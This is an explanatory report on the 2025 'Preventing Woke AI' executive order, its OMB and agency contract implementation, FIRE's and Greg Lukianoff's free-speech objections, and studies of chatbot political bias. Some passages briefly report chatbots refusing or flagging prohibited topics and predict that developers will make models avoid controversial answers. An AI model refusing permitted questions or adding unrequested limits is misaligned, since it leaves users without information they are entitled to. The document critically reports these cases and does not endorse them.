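# FIRE and Greg Lukianoff on Trump's 2025 "Preventing Woke AI" Executive Order

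## What does the order require of companies that sell AI to the government?

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order directs federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that are truthful and ideologically neutral. LLMs are AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The order sets terms for government purchases, so a company that sells only to private customers has no duties under it.

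Greg Lukianoff objected to the government deciding what counts as neutral, although he has long complained that chatbots carry ideological bias. He heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a nonpartisan US free-speech organization. FIRE began in 1999 by defending students and professors whose universities punished them for their speech, and in 2022 it extended its work beyond campuses.

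### Trump's case for the order

Trump gives his reasons in the opening section of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Americans will depend on AI to learn and to get information, he argues, and "ideological biases or social agendas" in a model can distort what it produces. He singles out one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and calls it "an existential threat to reliable AI". In an AI model, according to the order, DEI includes:

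- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating racial or sexual representation in outputs
- incorporating concepts "like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism"
- discriminating by race or sex

A distorted fact is an error that anyone can check, while unconscious bias is a subject that psychologists study and argue about, and a model that explains it hasn't obviously distorted anything. The order doesn't define "incorporation" in a way that separates a model that pushes such an idea from one that can merely discuss it.

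Trump then gives three examples, without naming a company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for images of them. (This matches a February 2024 episode after which Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people.) Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government*, repeats the first and third examples but leaves out the second.

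Some of the three examples support the order better than others. Two concern pictures, while the order's binding rules cover models that answer in natural language. Only the example of the historical figures is plainly a matter of accuracy. The misgendering answer is a moral judgment that most people would probably find absurd, but it can't be proven false from the historical record.

Trump limits his argument to what the government buys. He writes that it should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market, but that as a buyer it has an obligation to avoid models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The distinction matters legally because of the rule against viewpoint discrimination, which is government treatment of speech that depends on the opinion expressed. The First Amendment almost always forbids this when the government regulates private speech. A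 law that barred every chatbot in the country from favoring DEI would very likely be viewpoint discrimination of this kind. The government has more freedom when it buys, though how much more is disputed. There is also a risk of jawboning, in which the government informally pressures a private company to suppress or change speech that the government could not lawfully ban.

### The two Unbiased AI Principles

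The core of the order is a pair of conditions that it calls the Unbiased AI Principles.

**Truth-seeking** requires a model to answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and its answer must make the uncertainty clear when good sources are missing or disagree.

**Ideological neutrality** requires models to be nonpartisan and bans manipulating their answers to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

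Under that exception, a federal employee who asks for the best case for affirmative action can have it, because the user prompted the judgment. A developer can also keep an ideological instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything) if the user can easily find it. The word "intentionally" also narrows the rule, because it excludes a slant that a model picked up from its training text without anyone intending it.

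The order's neutrality requirement can be read as limiting what a model may favor, or only what a developer may hide. The ban on manipulating responses supports the first reading, because it makes no exception for developers who disclose the manipulation. But in the section on implementation, Trump describes ideological neutrality as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments", and lets vendors meet it by disclosing documents. On that second reading, a company could sell the government a model with a political lean as long as it disclosed it. A cautious vendor wouldn't risk a contract on this, because the order names the one dogma Trump has in mind.

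Agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the order's principles. That wording covers how a company built its model, and companies usually build one model for all their customers. A vendor might be able to comply by using a separate system prompt for federal users, but changing the training would also change the model its other customers get.

### From the order to a contract

The order binds agencies, which must pass its requirements on to vendors through contracts. Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, 120 days to write guidance for agencies. Most of his instructions for that guidance favor the vendors. OMB had to account for technical limits on compliance, avoid over-prescription and leave companies room for different approaches. It also had to let vendors show neutrality by disclosing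 a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Where practicable, it had to avoid requiring them to disclose model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which companies guard closely. Finally, OMB had to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems.

Once the guidance was out, each agency had to require compliance with the principles in every new LLM contract and, where practicable, in existing ones. A vendor that breaks the terms gets a "reasonable period to cure" the problem. If the agency then ends the contract over the failure, the vendor pays the decommissioning costs. The order doesn't specify or cap those costs, which could be large for a model that an agency has built into its daily systems.

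### OMB's guidance of December 2025

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates both principles almost word for word but drops the phrase "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. It keeps the exception for judgments that users prompt or can see.

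Every agency that seeks bids for an LLM must request four things from the vendor:

1. an acceptable use policy, which separates proper from improper uses of the product
2. a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores
3. resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
4. a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles

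These requirements are easy to meet. Large AI developers already publish most of these documents for their ordinary customers. Only the feedback channel specifically concerns ideology, and a general inbox would satisfy that requirement.

An agency that wants more assurance can also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that the vendor's filters block, and an account of any training done outside the United States. It can ask for the results of bias tests, such as those in which a tester puts matching questions from opposite political sides and compares the answers. Resellers may have to disclose what they changed in another company's model. Agencies may also ask about any change that a vendor made to comply with rules from a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". That wording covers European law and state laws against algorithmic discrimination, such as Colorado's SB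 205 of 2024, which require developers or users of AI to guard against discriminatory results.

OMB did not prescribe a test for neutrality or set a passing score. It accounted for practical limits mainly by recognizing that a reseller knows less about a model than its developer does, and that neutrality is barely an issue in some contracts. For example, OMB observed that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

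The sanctions are firmer. Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report offending outputs. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. The guidance expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

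### What agencies put in their contracts

The Department of Energy turned these requirements into a contract clause, which appears in its May 8 letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The clause requires that a model's default answers not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless the user explicitly requests a perspective. Vendors must test for ideological bias and fix what the government finds, at their own expense. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation within the cure period, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations or end the contract.

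This clause is fairer than the order in that it protects every viewpoint equally and doesn't mention DEI, but it is also stricter. The letter's definitions repeat the exception for judgments that users can readily see, but the clause that vendors sign does not, so disclosing a slant would not clearly excuse it. Read literally, the ban on disadvantaging any viewpoint can also conflict with truth-seeking, because a model that gives the age of the Earth as 4.5 billion years disadvantages the view that it is 6,000. The clause does not cover the department's management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of its national laboratories.

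The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, took longer and changed its approach twice. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and was harsher than the order in several ways. It named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma and dropped the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can see. It let the government run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" without having to show them to the vendor. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) that the draft also left out the period Trump had ordered for vendors to fix violations.

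GSA's second draft, in June, kept the principles but removed the reference to DEI. According to Crowell & Moring, the draft also added written notice and a chance to fix violations before termination, a cap on decommissioning costs and protection for trade secrets. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had objections to the draft, some of them about the principles.

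The version GSA issued at the end of September contains much less about ideology. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and nearly every mention of the Unbiased AI Principles. The remaining requirements are close to the truth-seeking principle. Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to build models that put accuracy and objectivity first, and the models must acknowledge uncertainty. Vendors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. A vendor's share of decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order. But GSA kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", and it can now suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem.

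The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA planned to add it on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts through which agencies order commercial products. Formal rulemaking is still to come.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the change with *"Hallelujah"*, which Will (2026) took as its title. She saw the change as a sign of "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". But Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could label content ideological and then refuse to work with its maker. Her worry seems fair, because the definitions that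 once accompanied the phrase are gone, but the government can still test for such content. GSA also can't repeal the order. Vendors must still hand over documents about the principles on request, and the Energy Department's letter, which has a stricter clause, has no expiry date.

As of early December 2026, no reports had surfaced of an agency refusing or ending a contract because a model violated the Unbiased AI Principles. This is only weak evidence that the order has had no effect, because the contract terms are new, an agency may never publicly explain why it passed over a bidder, and a vendor that adjusts its model in advance leaves no dispute to report.

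In 2026 the government tried to cut off Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in what the law firm Burr & Forman called a "very public breakup" in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The dispute was over the limits Anthropic set on military use of its model, and the reported grounds did not include ideological bias. In August a federal district judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). A federal appeals court then upheld a parallel Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, made under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

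## What did Lukianoff and FIRE object to?

Lukianoff's only known comment on the order is a short remark that R Street, a free-market think tank, quoted in its own critique. He objected to "having the government decide what those principles mean in practice", which he said is "where things always get hairy". The quotation starts mid-sentence and omits what "those principles" refers to, so it is unclear whether Lukianoff first praised truth-seeking and neutrality as goals.

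His complaint is about who decides. In the passage R Street quotes, he doesn't call the principles bad or claim that the order violates the First Amendment. Because he says "always," his point is about governments in general and would apply equally to a Democratic president's idea of a neutral chatbot.

R Street used the remark to support a slightly different point, that the order's vague terms give this and future administrations wide leeway to interpret them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ends, according to Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025). Better drafting could partly fix the vagueness, for example if OMB published a list of test questions and a passing score. That wouldn't satisfy Lukianoff, because an official would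 still have picked the questions.

FIRE itself doesn't appear to have published a statement on the order. When four advocacy groups urged GSA in August 2026 to drop the "unbiased AI" terms from its contracts, EPIC (2026) did not list FIRE among the signatories. FIRE also doesn't oppose every order aimed at DEI. After Trump signed two orders against DEI programs in January 2025, FIRE concluded that they appeared to avoid First Amendment problems and promised to watch how agencies carried them out. FIRE's broader arguments about AI come from other disputes, so applying them to this order is an inference.

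### Why FIRE treats AI output as speech

FIRE starts from the claim that the First Amendment covers what AI systems produce. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* bases this claim on the rights of the engineers who build a model and the users who prompt it, not on any rights of the chatbot. It compares their craft to that of writers, directors and journalists. Another article on FIRE's website compares AI to the printing press, which spread misinformation but also made the Enlightenment possible. The article argues that the government can't regulate the press any more than it can regulate the words on the page, and that the same rule should hold for AI.

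The comparison to a printing press works better for users than for developers. Unlike a press, an LLM composes sentences that nobody at the company wrote or foresaw, so FIRE needs a further reason to count them as the company's expression.

In June 2026, FIRE and four other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon (FIRE, 2026). They argued that people at Anthropic chose the data that trained Claude, wrote the principles the model learned to use to check and revise its answers, and decided what it should refuse. Changing those directions changes the answers. On this view, an answer carries out the developers' editorial decisions even when no employee has seen it, so the government compels speech when it makes a company change the directions and compels silence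 when it makes the company drop an answer.

The main precedent in the brief is *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. The majority treated a platform's choices about what to show as the platform's own expression and warned against letting the government change private speech to achieve "its own conception of speech nirvana". This supports arguments against a neutrality rule because both states had defended their laws as a cure for platforms' bias against conservatives. But the platforms in *Moody* were choosing among posts written by people, and the Court did not decide how the First Amendment applies to text that a model generates. To address this difference, the brief cites a 2025 appeals court decision that likened algorithms following human editorial directions to traditional media with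 human editors.

FIRE's argument applies best to features that a developer chose, such as a written principle it trained the model to follow, because that is something like an editorial choice. The argument is weaker for a slant that the model picked up from its training text without anyone choosing it. The order's neutrality principle covers partisan judgments that developers "intentionally encode", so it targets the features with the strongest claim to protection under FIRE's argument.

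The brief also quotes a March 2026 essay by Lukianoff about the Pentagon dispute, in which he described Claude as a system that "talks, explains, summarizes, argues, and refuses". In its title he argued for a "separation of power and truth". He had raised the same worry in his remark about the order, that officials would decide what is true. The Pentagon dispute was instead about limits on military use, but FIRE argued that ideology was involved there too, noting that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "ideological whims" and that Trump had called the company "WOKE".

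### The doubt in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Courts have not settled whether AI output is protected speech, as FIRE argues. The best-known setback for that view came in a case unrelated to politics. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people chat with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, let most of the suit proceed. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

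FIRE filed a friend-of-the-court brief arguing that the First Amendment protects this technology. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so a higher court is unlikely to rule on the question in this case. Conway's doubt is one trial judge's view from early in the case, and it doesn't bind other courts.

FIRE warned that if courts adopted this view, "nothing would stop government officials from just mandating outputs". That goes too far, because users have their own First Amendment right to receive information, and Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. A court could also hold a company responsible for a chatbot that harms a child and still forbid the state from dictating the chatbot's politics.

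Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), rejects FIRE's broad premise but shares its fear of official control. On a 2026 panel, she rejected both the claim that everything an AI system does is speech and the claim that nothing is, but she said that officials who want to control the information and viewpoints people see were probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026). Barthold (2026) is closer to FIRE's position, arguing in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as speech works out better than letting the government determine which answers a model may give. The question was still open in November 2026, when three First Amendment experts debated it at Vanderbilt Law School, as Lensing (2026) describes in *Silicon Speech*.

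### Missouri's letters about antisemitism

FIRE then argues that if AI output is the speech of developers and users, officials who pressure a developer to alter or delete answers are censoring that speech, even if they never pass a law. FIRE's main example of such pressure dates from the same month as the order.

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots had responded when asked to "rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". Bailey alleged that the chatbots had put Trump last. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes from the letters, in which he threatened the companies with a claim for deceptive business practices.

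Bailey's theory was that the companies had misled consumers by presenting their chatbots as tools that collect facts from the web and pass them on "free from distortion or bias". On this theory, a customer who got a biased answer had not received what the company promised. To show that ChatGPT's answer was "objectively" wrong, Bailey cited Trump's Jewish relatives, his decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, and the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements that normalized relations between Israel and several Arab states. Bailey also demanded "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a "deliberately curated response". Platformer pointed out that this could cover almost every document about how a company trains its model.

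This theory is partly reasonable, since a company that advertised an impartial chatbot while secretly instructing it to rank Trump last might well be deceiving its customers. But Bailey was still asking for evidence of any such instruction. He offered the ranking itself as the sign of deception, and that argument works only if a correct ranking exists.

FIRE replied that consumer protection law exists for things like faulty toasters and false advertising, and that Bailey was using it to turn political speech into grounds for a fraud investigation. Two law professors who spoke to Platformer also thought the companies would win in court. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that Bailey's power to enforce consumer law did not let him threaten an investigation to change what companies' products say about Trump. The relevant precedent is *NRA v. Vullo*, a 2024 case in which the National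 Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressuring insurers to stop doing business with it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such coercion violated the First Amendment if the NRA's account was true.

Evelyn Douek of Stanford called the fraud claim "performatively ridiculous". She added that the legal rule doesn't matter much if companies have political reasons to appease officials instead of fighting them.

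Bailey never sued. FIRE wrote that his threat "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its answers, but gave no evidence that OpenAI or any other company did so. The episode shows only that an official tried to change a chatbot's political answers. FIRE's other example of government pressure, OpenAI's warning that it may scan users' conversations and report some to the police, is weaker because FIRE doesn't show that any official asked for that policy.

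### Missouri on the other side in *Murthy*

FIRE found it ironic that Bailey sent these letters, which pressed private companies over speech that Missouri couldn't ban. He had represented Missouri in *Murthy v. Missouri*, which ended a year earlier. In that case, Missouri and Louisiana accused the Biden administration of pressuring social media companies into removing posts about COVID-19. Bailey argued that federal officials had violated the First Amendment by coercing private companies to police speech that the government couldn't ban itself.

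The comparison is fair, and if anything it understates the problem with the letters, because Bailey openly threatened legal action, while much of the argument in *Murthy* was over whether federal officials had made threats at all or had only tried to persuade. However, *Murthy* set no rule against what he did. The Supreme Court decided in 2024 that the states and social media users who sued lacked standing, because they had not shown an injury traceable to the federal officials. It never ruled on whether the pressure was lawful, so critics of Bailey's letters rely on *Vullo*.

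### Would the same answer be "truth-seeking"?

If a chatbot bought by a federal agency answered an employee's question with the same ranking, the truth-seeking principle would require the answer to be accurate and to state any uncertainty.

The events Bailey cited did happen, and a model that denied them would fail this test. But to rank the presidents, the model would also have to decide how much weight to give a president's policy toward Israel, his remarks about Jews, his treatment of antisemitic supporters, or the number of antisemitic incidents during his term. The historical record doesn't supply those weights, so an answer that respected the principle would probably lay out the evidence and explain that the order depends on what the reader counts. A bare list would fall short just as badly with Trump at the top as at the bottom, although Bailey complained only about his being at the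 bottom.

The ranking might not violate the neutrality principle either. The user asked for a judgment, and if the low placement came from the training text, no developer intentionally encoded it. So a vendor would have a decent defense in theory.

Whether the defense succeeded would depend on who heard it. The employee could report the answer through the feedback channel that OMB requires, and agency officials would then decide whether it violated the contract. Those officials work for the president whom the chatbot had ranked last. A vendor could challenge their decision in court, but it might have lost the contract by then, and rewriting the answer would be much cheaper. Lukianoff's remark has the most force in a case like this, where the principle can be sensible but the person applying it has a stake in the result. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* similarly asks what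 the ban on "ideological dogmas" means in practice.

Bailey's letters are still an imperfect comparison for the order. He was a law enforcement official threatening companies over answers they gave to the public, while an agency under the order would be judging a product it had paid for. The order's defenders rely on that difference.

### Definitions that change with elections

Third, FIRE argues that whoever holds power will define neutrality. It says that "free expression shouldn't rise and fall with the party in power" and warns that engineers will otherwise have to reshape their models for each new political climate. R Street likewise predicts that different parties will target different kinds of speech under the order.

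There is already some evidence for this. Brookings notes that President Biden emphasized protecting people from discrimination by AI, particularly when the government uses it, while Trump called that focus on equity "toxic". It concludes that Trump's view is "the inverse" of Biden's. A future president could keep both Unbiased AI Principles word for word and name a different dogma. GSA's contract terms on ideology changed twice in 2026 even under the same president.

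TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) takes the worry much further. It likens an LLM under government control to a Soviet library in which new histories replaced the old ones, except that officials could have the model rewritten quickly and silently. This greatly exaggerates what the order does, because agencies' purchasing terms don't give the government control of the models everyone else uses. The point about silence is more relevant, since a reader can compare two editions of a history book, but few users would notice that a chatbot had become slightly more flattering about a president.

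### The SMART Act

FIRE's proposed remedy is a model bill, the Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act, which would make federal officials disclose what they say to any "interactive computer service" about moderating content. FIRE counts chatbots among those services. Developers, users and the public could then see when an official had tried to influence what an AI system tells people.

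FIRE wants a statute because a president acting alone can undo an executive order. It made that argument in January 2025 while discussing Trump's order telling federal agencies to stop pressuring platforms to censor lawful speech. R Street wrote that "Preventing Woke AI", issued six months later, runs counter to the administration's own view that the government should stay out of private platforms' decisions about speech.

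The SMART Act would not have affected Bailey, who was a state official. FIRE suggests similar laws for the states, but a duty to disclose would have done little to deter him, since publicity was part of his method and he announced his letters in a press release. The bill would do more about private pressure. Under the order, an official could tell a vendor over the phone that an answer about Trump looks ideological, and the vendor could change the model without anyone else knowing. The SMART Act would cover that call only if a complaint under a contract counts as a communication about "moderating content", and FIRE's description of the bill doesn't discuss government purchases. Even if the bill did apply, the official would still decide what counts as neutral.

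## How does the objection fit with Lukianoff's own criticism of chatbot bias?

Lukianoff agrees with Trump that chatbots carry an ideological slant, and he told Congress so more than a year before the order. In February 2024 he testified before a House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government. In his written statement, which FIRE published as *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, he mostly warned about regulation. He feared most a panic in which a few Americans would decide for everyone else, in the name of "safety" or "alignment", which ideas and even which questions AI may handle.

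He then argued against letting OpenAI and a few other companies dominate, because their models share a bias. He said trust in experts and universities had plummeted largely because much of the "expert class" shares the same ideological biases, and that this bias is "often found baked into existing AI". Without competition, he warned, the dominant models' answers could become a mass of supposedly official facts that nobody can trust. He added that AI programs flag or refuse questions on prohibited topics, and compared this to campus hate-speech rules that had led to people being punished for reading about racism. He favored decentralized development, with many models competing.

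Unlike Trump's order, which gives three examples of chatbot bias, Lukianoff gave no example of a biased answer or a prohibited topic. His later statements are no more specific. In April 2026 he and Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, wrote in the institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* that "many current models reflect elite biases". In June, *AI links, 6/21/2026* (Kling, 2026) quoted him warning that an AI that enforced "elite consensus" wouldn't need to ban books, because it could make certain questions harder to ask.

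Another difference is that Trump objects to a particular ideology in the models, while Lukianoff objects to a few like-minded companies supplying most of the answers, which should worry him even if those companies were conservative. In the April essay, he and Thierer told conservatives not to "build a right-coded censorship machine to fight a left-coded one". They were writing about AI laws in general and didn't mention the order.

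### The 2025 essay on state AI laws

Lukianoff had already used this argument against laws that came mostly from the left. In spring 2025, he, Thierer and a third author criticized algorithmic discrimination laws in R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*. The essay identifies its authors only as Greg, Adam and Dean. "Dean" is almost certainly Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst whom FIRE identified at about that time as working at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. Ball later advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and had left by August 2025, when he discussed the administration's AI Action Plan on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He doesn't appear to have designed the order, which Axios (2025) credited to two other White House officials, David Sacks and Sriram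 Krishnan.

The essay opens with an analogy in which a bigot discriminates against a couple because of their race. The authorities discover that he had borrowed library books that inspired him, and instead of punishing him, they fine the library and then the publisher. The essay argues that the law should punish people who discriminate, not whoever supplied them with information.

This fits a chatbot that answers questions better than it fits software that scores job applicants, because the scoring software shapes the decision and there may be no bigot to punish. Colorado's SB 205 mainly targeted the second kind of use. The authors reply that older laws already cover it, and cite a 2023 statement in which four federal agencies said their existing powers apply to automated systems. On that view, an employer who unlawfully rejects applicants is liable whether or not a computer ranked them.

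The version of SB 205 that Colorado passed in 2024 applied when AI was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a school place or insurance. A business that used AI this way had to write a risk management plan and an assessment of each covered use. Developers had to supply documentation and manage their own risks. Both had to take "reasonable care" against foreseeable discrimination and could be liable for negligence.

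A company that sells a general-purpose model can't know which customers will use it to sort job applications. The authors predict that the company will protect itself by making the model avoid controversial answers for everyone, including a student asking about crime statistics. FIRE similarly argued that a Texas bill, TRAIGA, would lead developers to "handicap their models" so that the models never offer a recommendation someone might find discriminatory or merely offensive.

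The incentive is plausible, but the authors don't identify a developer that changed an answer because of a state law. Elon Musk's company xAI has since taken up the theory. It sued Colorado in April 2026, according to Lukianoff and Thierer, arguing that the law pressures developers to make their systems reflect the state's moral views. Trump has also taken up the theory. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that "alter truthful AI model outputs", as GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* describes. Trump objects to states influencing model outputs, though his own purchasing rules do something similar through contracts.

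Lukianoff and his co-authors had expected this kind of problem. They thought the bias resulting from the state bills would probably lean toward what they called "social justice fundamentalism", because many of the bills grew out of Biden-era policy. But they also warned that the "pendulum can swing violently in the other direction", citing Trump's first two months back in office. Readers who feared their opponents' influence over AI, they wrote, should "think twice about wanting that kind of power for yourself". Lukianoff's objection to the order Trump signed a few months later was therefore consistent with what he had already said about both parties, although the essay concerned laws that bind private companies, while the order set terms for selling to the government.

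### Grants instead of rules

In May 2025, FIRE (2025) and the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that supports technologists interested in philosophy, launched the Truth-Seeking AI Grants. The program offers $1 million in cash and computing credits for open-source projects. A typical award is $1,000 to $10,000, and winners have 90 days to build a working prototype. FIRE suggested building a tool that challenges a user's assumptions, an arena where models debate before a live audience, and a public log of every answer a model gives. Lukianoff said that the First Amendment restrains governments, but free-speech principles "must also be translated into code".

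He explained why in a companion article, Reason's *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025), written with Brendan McCord of Cosmos and the Oxford researcher Philipp Koralus. They concede that constitutional protections check governments and don't oversee the private AI systems that filter what people see. Their example is a child with asthma who might benefit from an off-label treatment, but whose family never hears of it because an AI search shows only approved protocols. (Putting approved treatments first is usually good for the child, so the harm in this example comes from hiding the rest.)

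Their answer draws on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that because people make mistakes, they should welcome opposing views and keep questioning even accepted truths. For AI, the three authors want users to be able to compare models side by side and move their data freely between them.

Some of the grants deal directly with political bias. Cosmos announced the first 27 winners in August 2025 in *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*. One project would measure and adjust how models answer political orientation tests, another would detect censorship by comparing different models' outputs, and a third would publicly rank models on intellectual honesty and tolerance of dissent. Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* lists 33 more projects in the track Cosmos runs with FIRE, including a ledger of how models treat lawful but contested speech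 and a model trained on deliberately inconclusive prose in the manner of Montaigne.

Results so far are modest. Across all its grants, not only those it makes with FIRE, Cosmos points to a new nonprofit that evaluates AI, a popular learning app and papers at research conferences. It doesn't report that any major chatbot now answers political questions differently. A $10,000 grant also couldn't pay for a rival to ChatGPT. The *Reason* article acknowledges that almost no one can afford the computing needed to build even a copy of Meta's Llama 3. The program mostly pays for ways to check existing models, which is useful but doesn't create the field of competing models that Lukianoff asked Congress to protect.

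FIRE and Trump both call their goal "truth-seeking". FIRE uses the phrase for AI that raises counterarguments, flags open questions and prompts people to check the evidence, so it judges a model by whether users think better. Under the order, the test is whether the answer is accurate, objective and open about uncertainty, though a good model could meet both standards.

The bigger difference is that a bad definition of the goal does more harm in a federal contract than in a grant program. FIRE and Cosmos also have to decide what counts as truth-seeking when they choose whom to fund, but they can fund dozens of conflicting ideas at once, and rejected applicants can look for money elsewhere. A contract term needs a single meaning and an official to enforce it. FIRE wants to fund programs that challenge users' assumptions. If a federal employee used such a program without explicitly asking for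 an opposing view, it could violate the Energy Department's clause, which forbids models from disadvantaging any viewpoint by default.

### How good is the evidence of bias?

Lukianoff and Trump both start from the premise that chatbots are biased, and several groups have tested it. For the Washington Post, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind popular chatbots and limited each answer to 30 words. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the questions. A reporter then judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Post also asked each question five times and found that the results were fairly stable. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the shares for each model:

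| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite's description of Grok and Gemini as the most balanced is misleading for Grok. Gemini usually gave both sides. Grok picked one side almost three quarters of the time, though not always the same one, so someone who asked it a single question would probably get a one-sided answer.

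OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said the same of Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. The objection is fair, since 30 words leave little room for a second view. But Gemini usually fit both sides into 30 words, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

The Post didn't score accuracy. Gemini gave both sides on whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. The Post counted that as balance, but many people would consider it a flaw.

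In an earlier study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The raters saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more. The study measured perceived slant, and Hall acknowledges that an answer can seem neutral but be wrong, or seem biased but be correct.

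A third approach comes from Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*. David Rozado, who is also working on the FIRE-funded project about political orientation tests, combined four measures:

- whether a model's vocabulary is closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress
- the political leaning of its policy recommendations
- how warmly it writes about politicians and other public figures on each side
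- its scores on political orientation tests

He found that all 20 of the chat models he ranked leaned left, to varying degrees.

The studies agree much less about individual companies. Rozado ranked two Gemini models as the most biased of the 20, but Google was the least slanted company in both other tests. Stanford's raters saw DeepSeek's models as close to neutral, but a year later the Post found DeepSeek's model almost as one-sided as OpenAI's. Some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in the models, because the researchers tested different versions. The general lean to the left is well supported, but a ranking from any one test isn't a sound basis for choosing a vendor.

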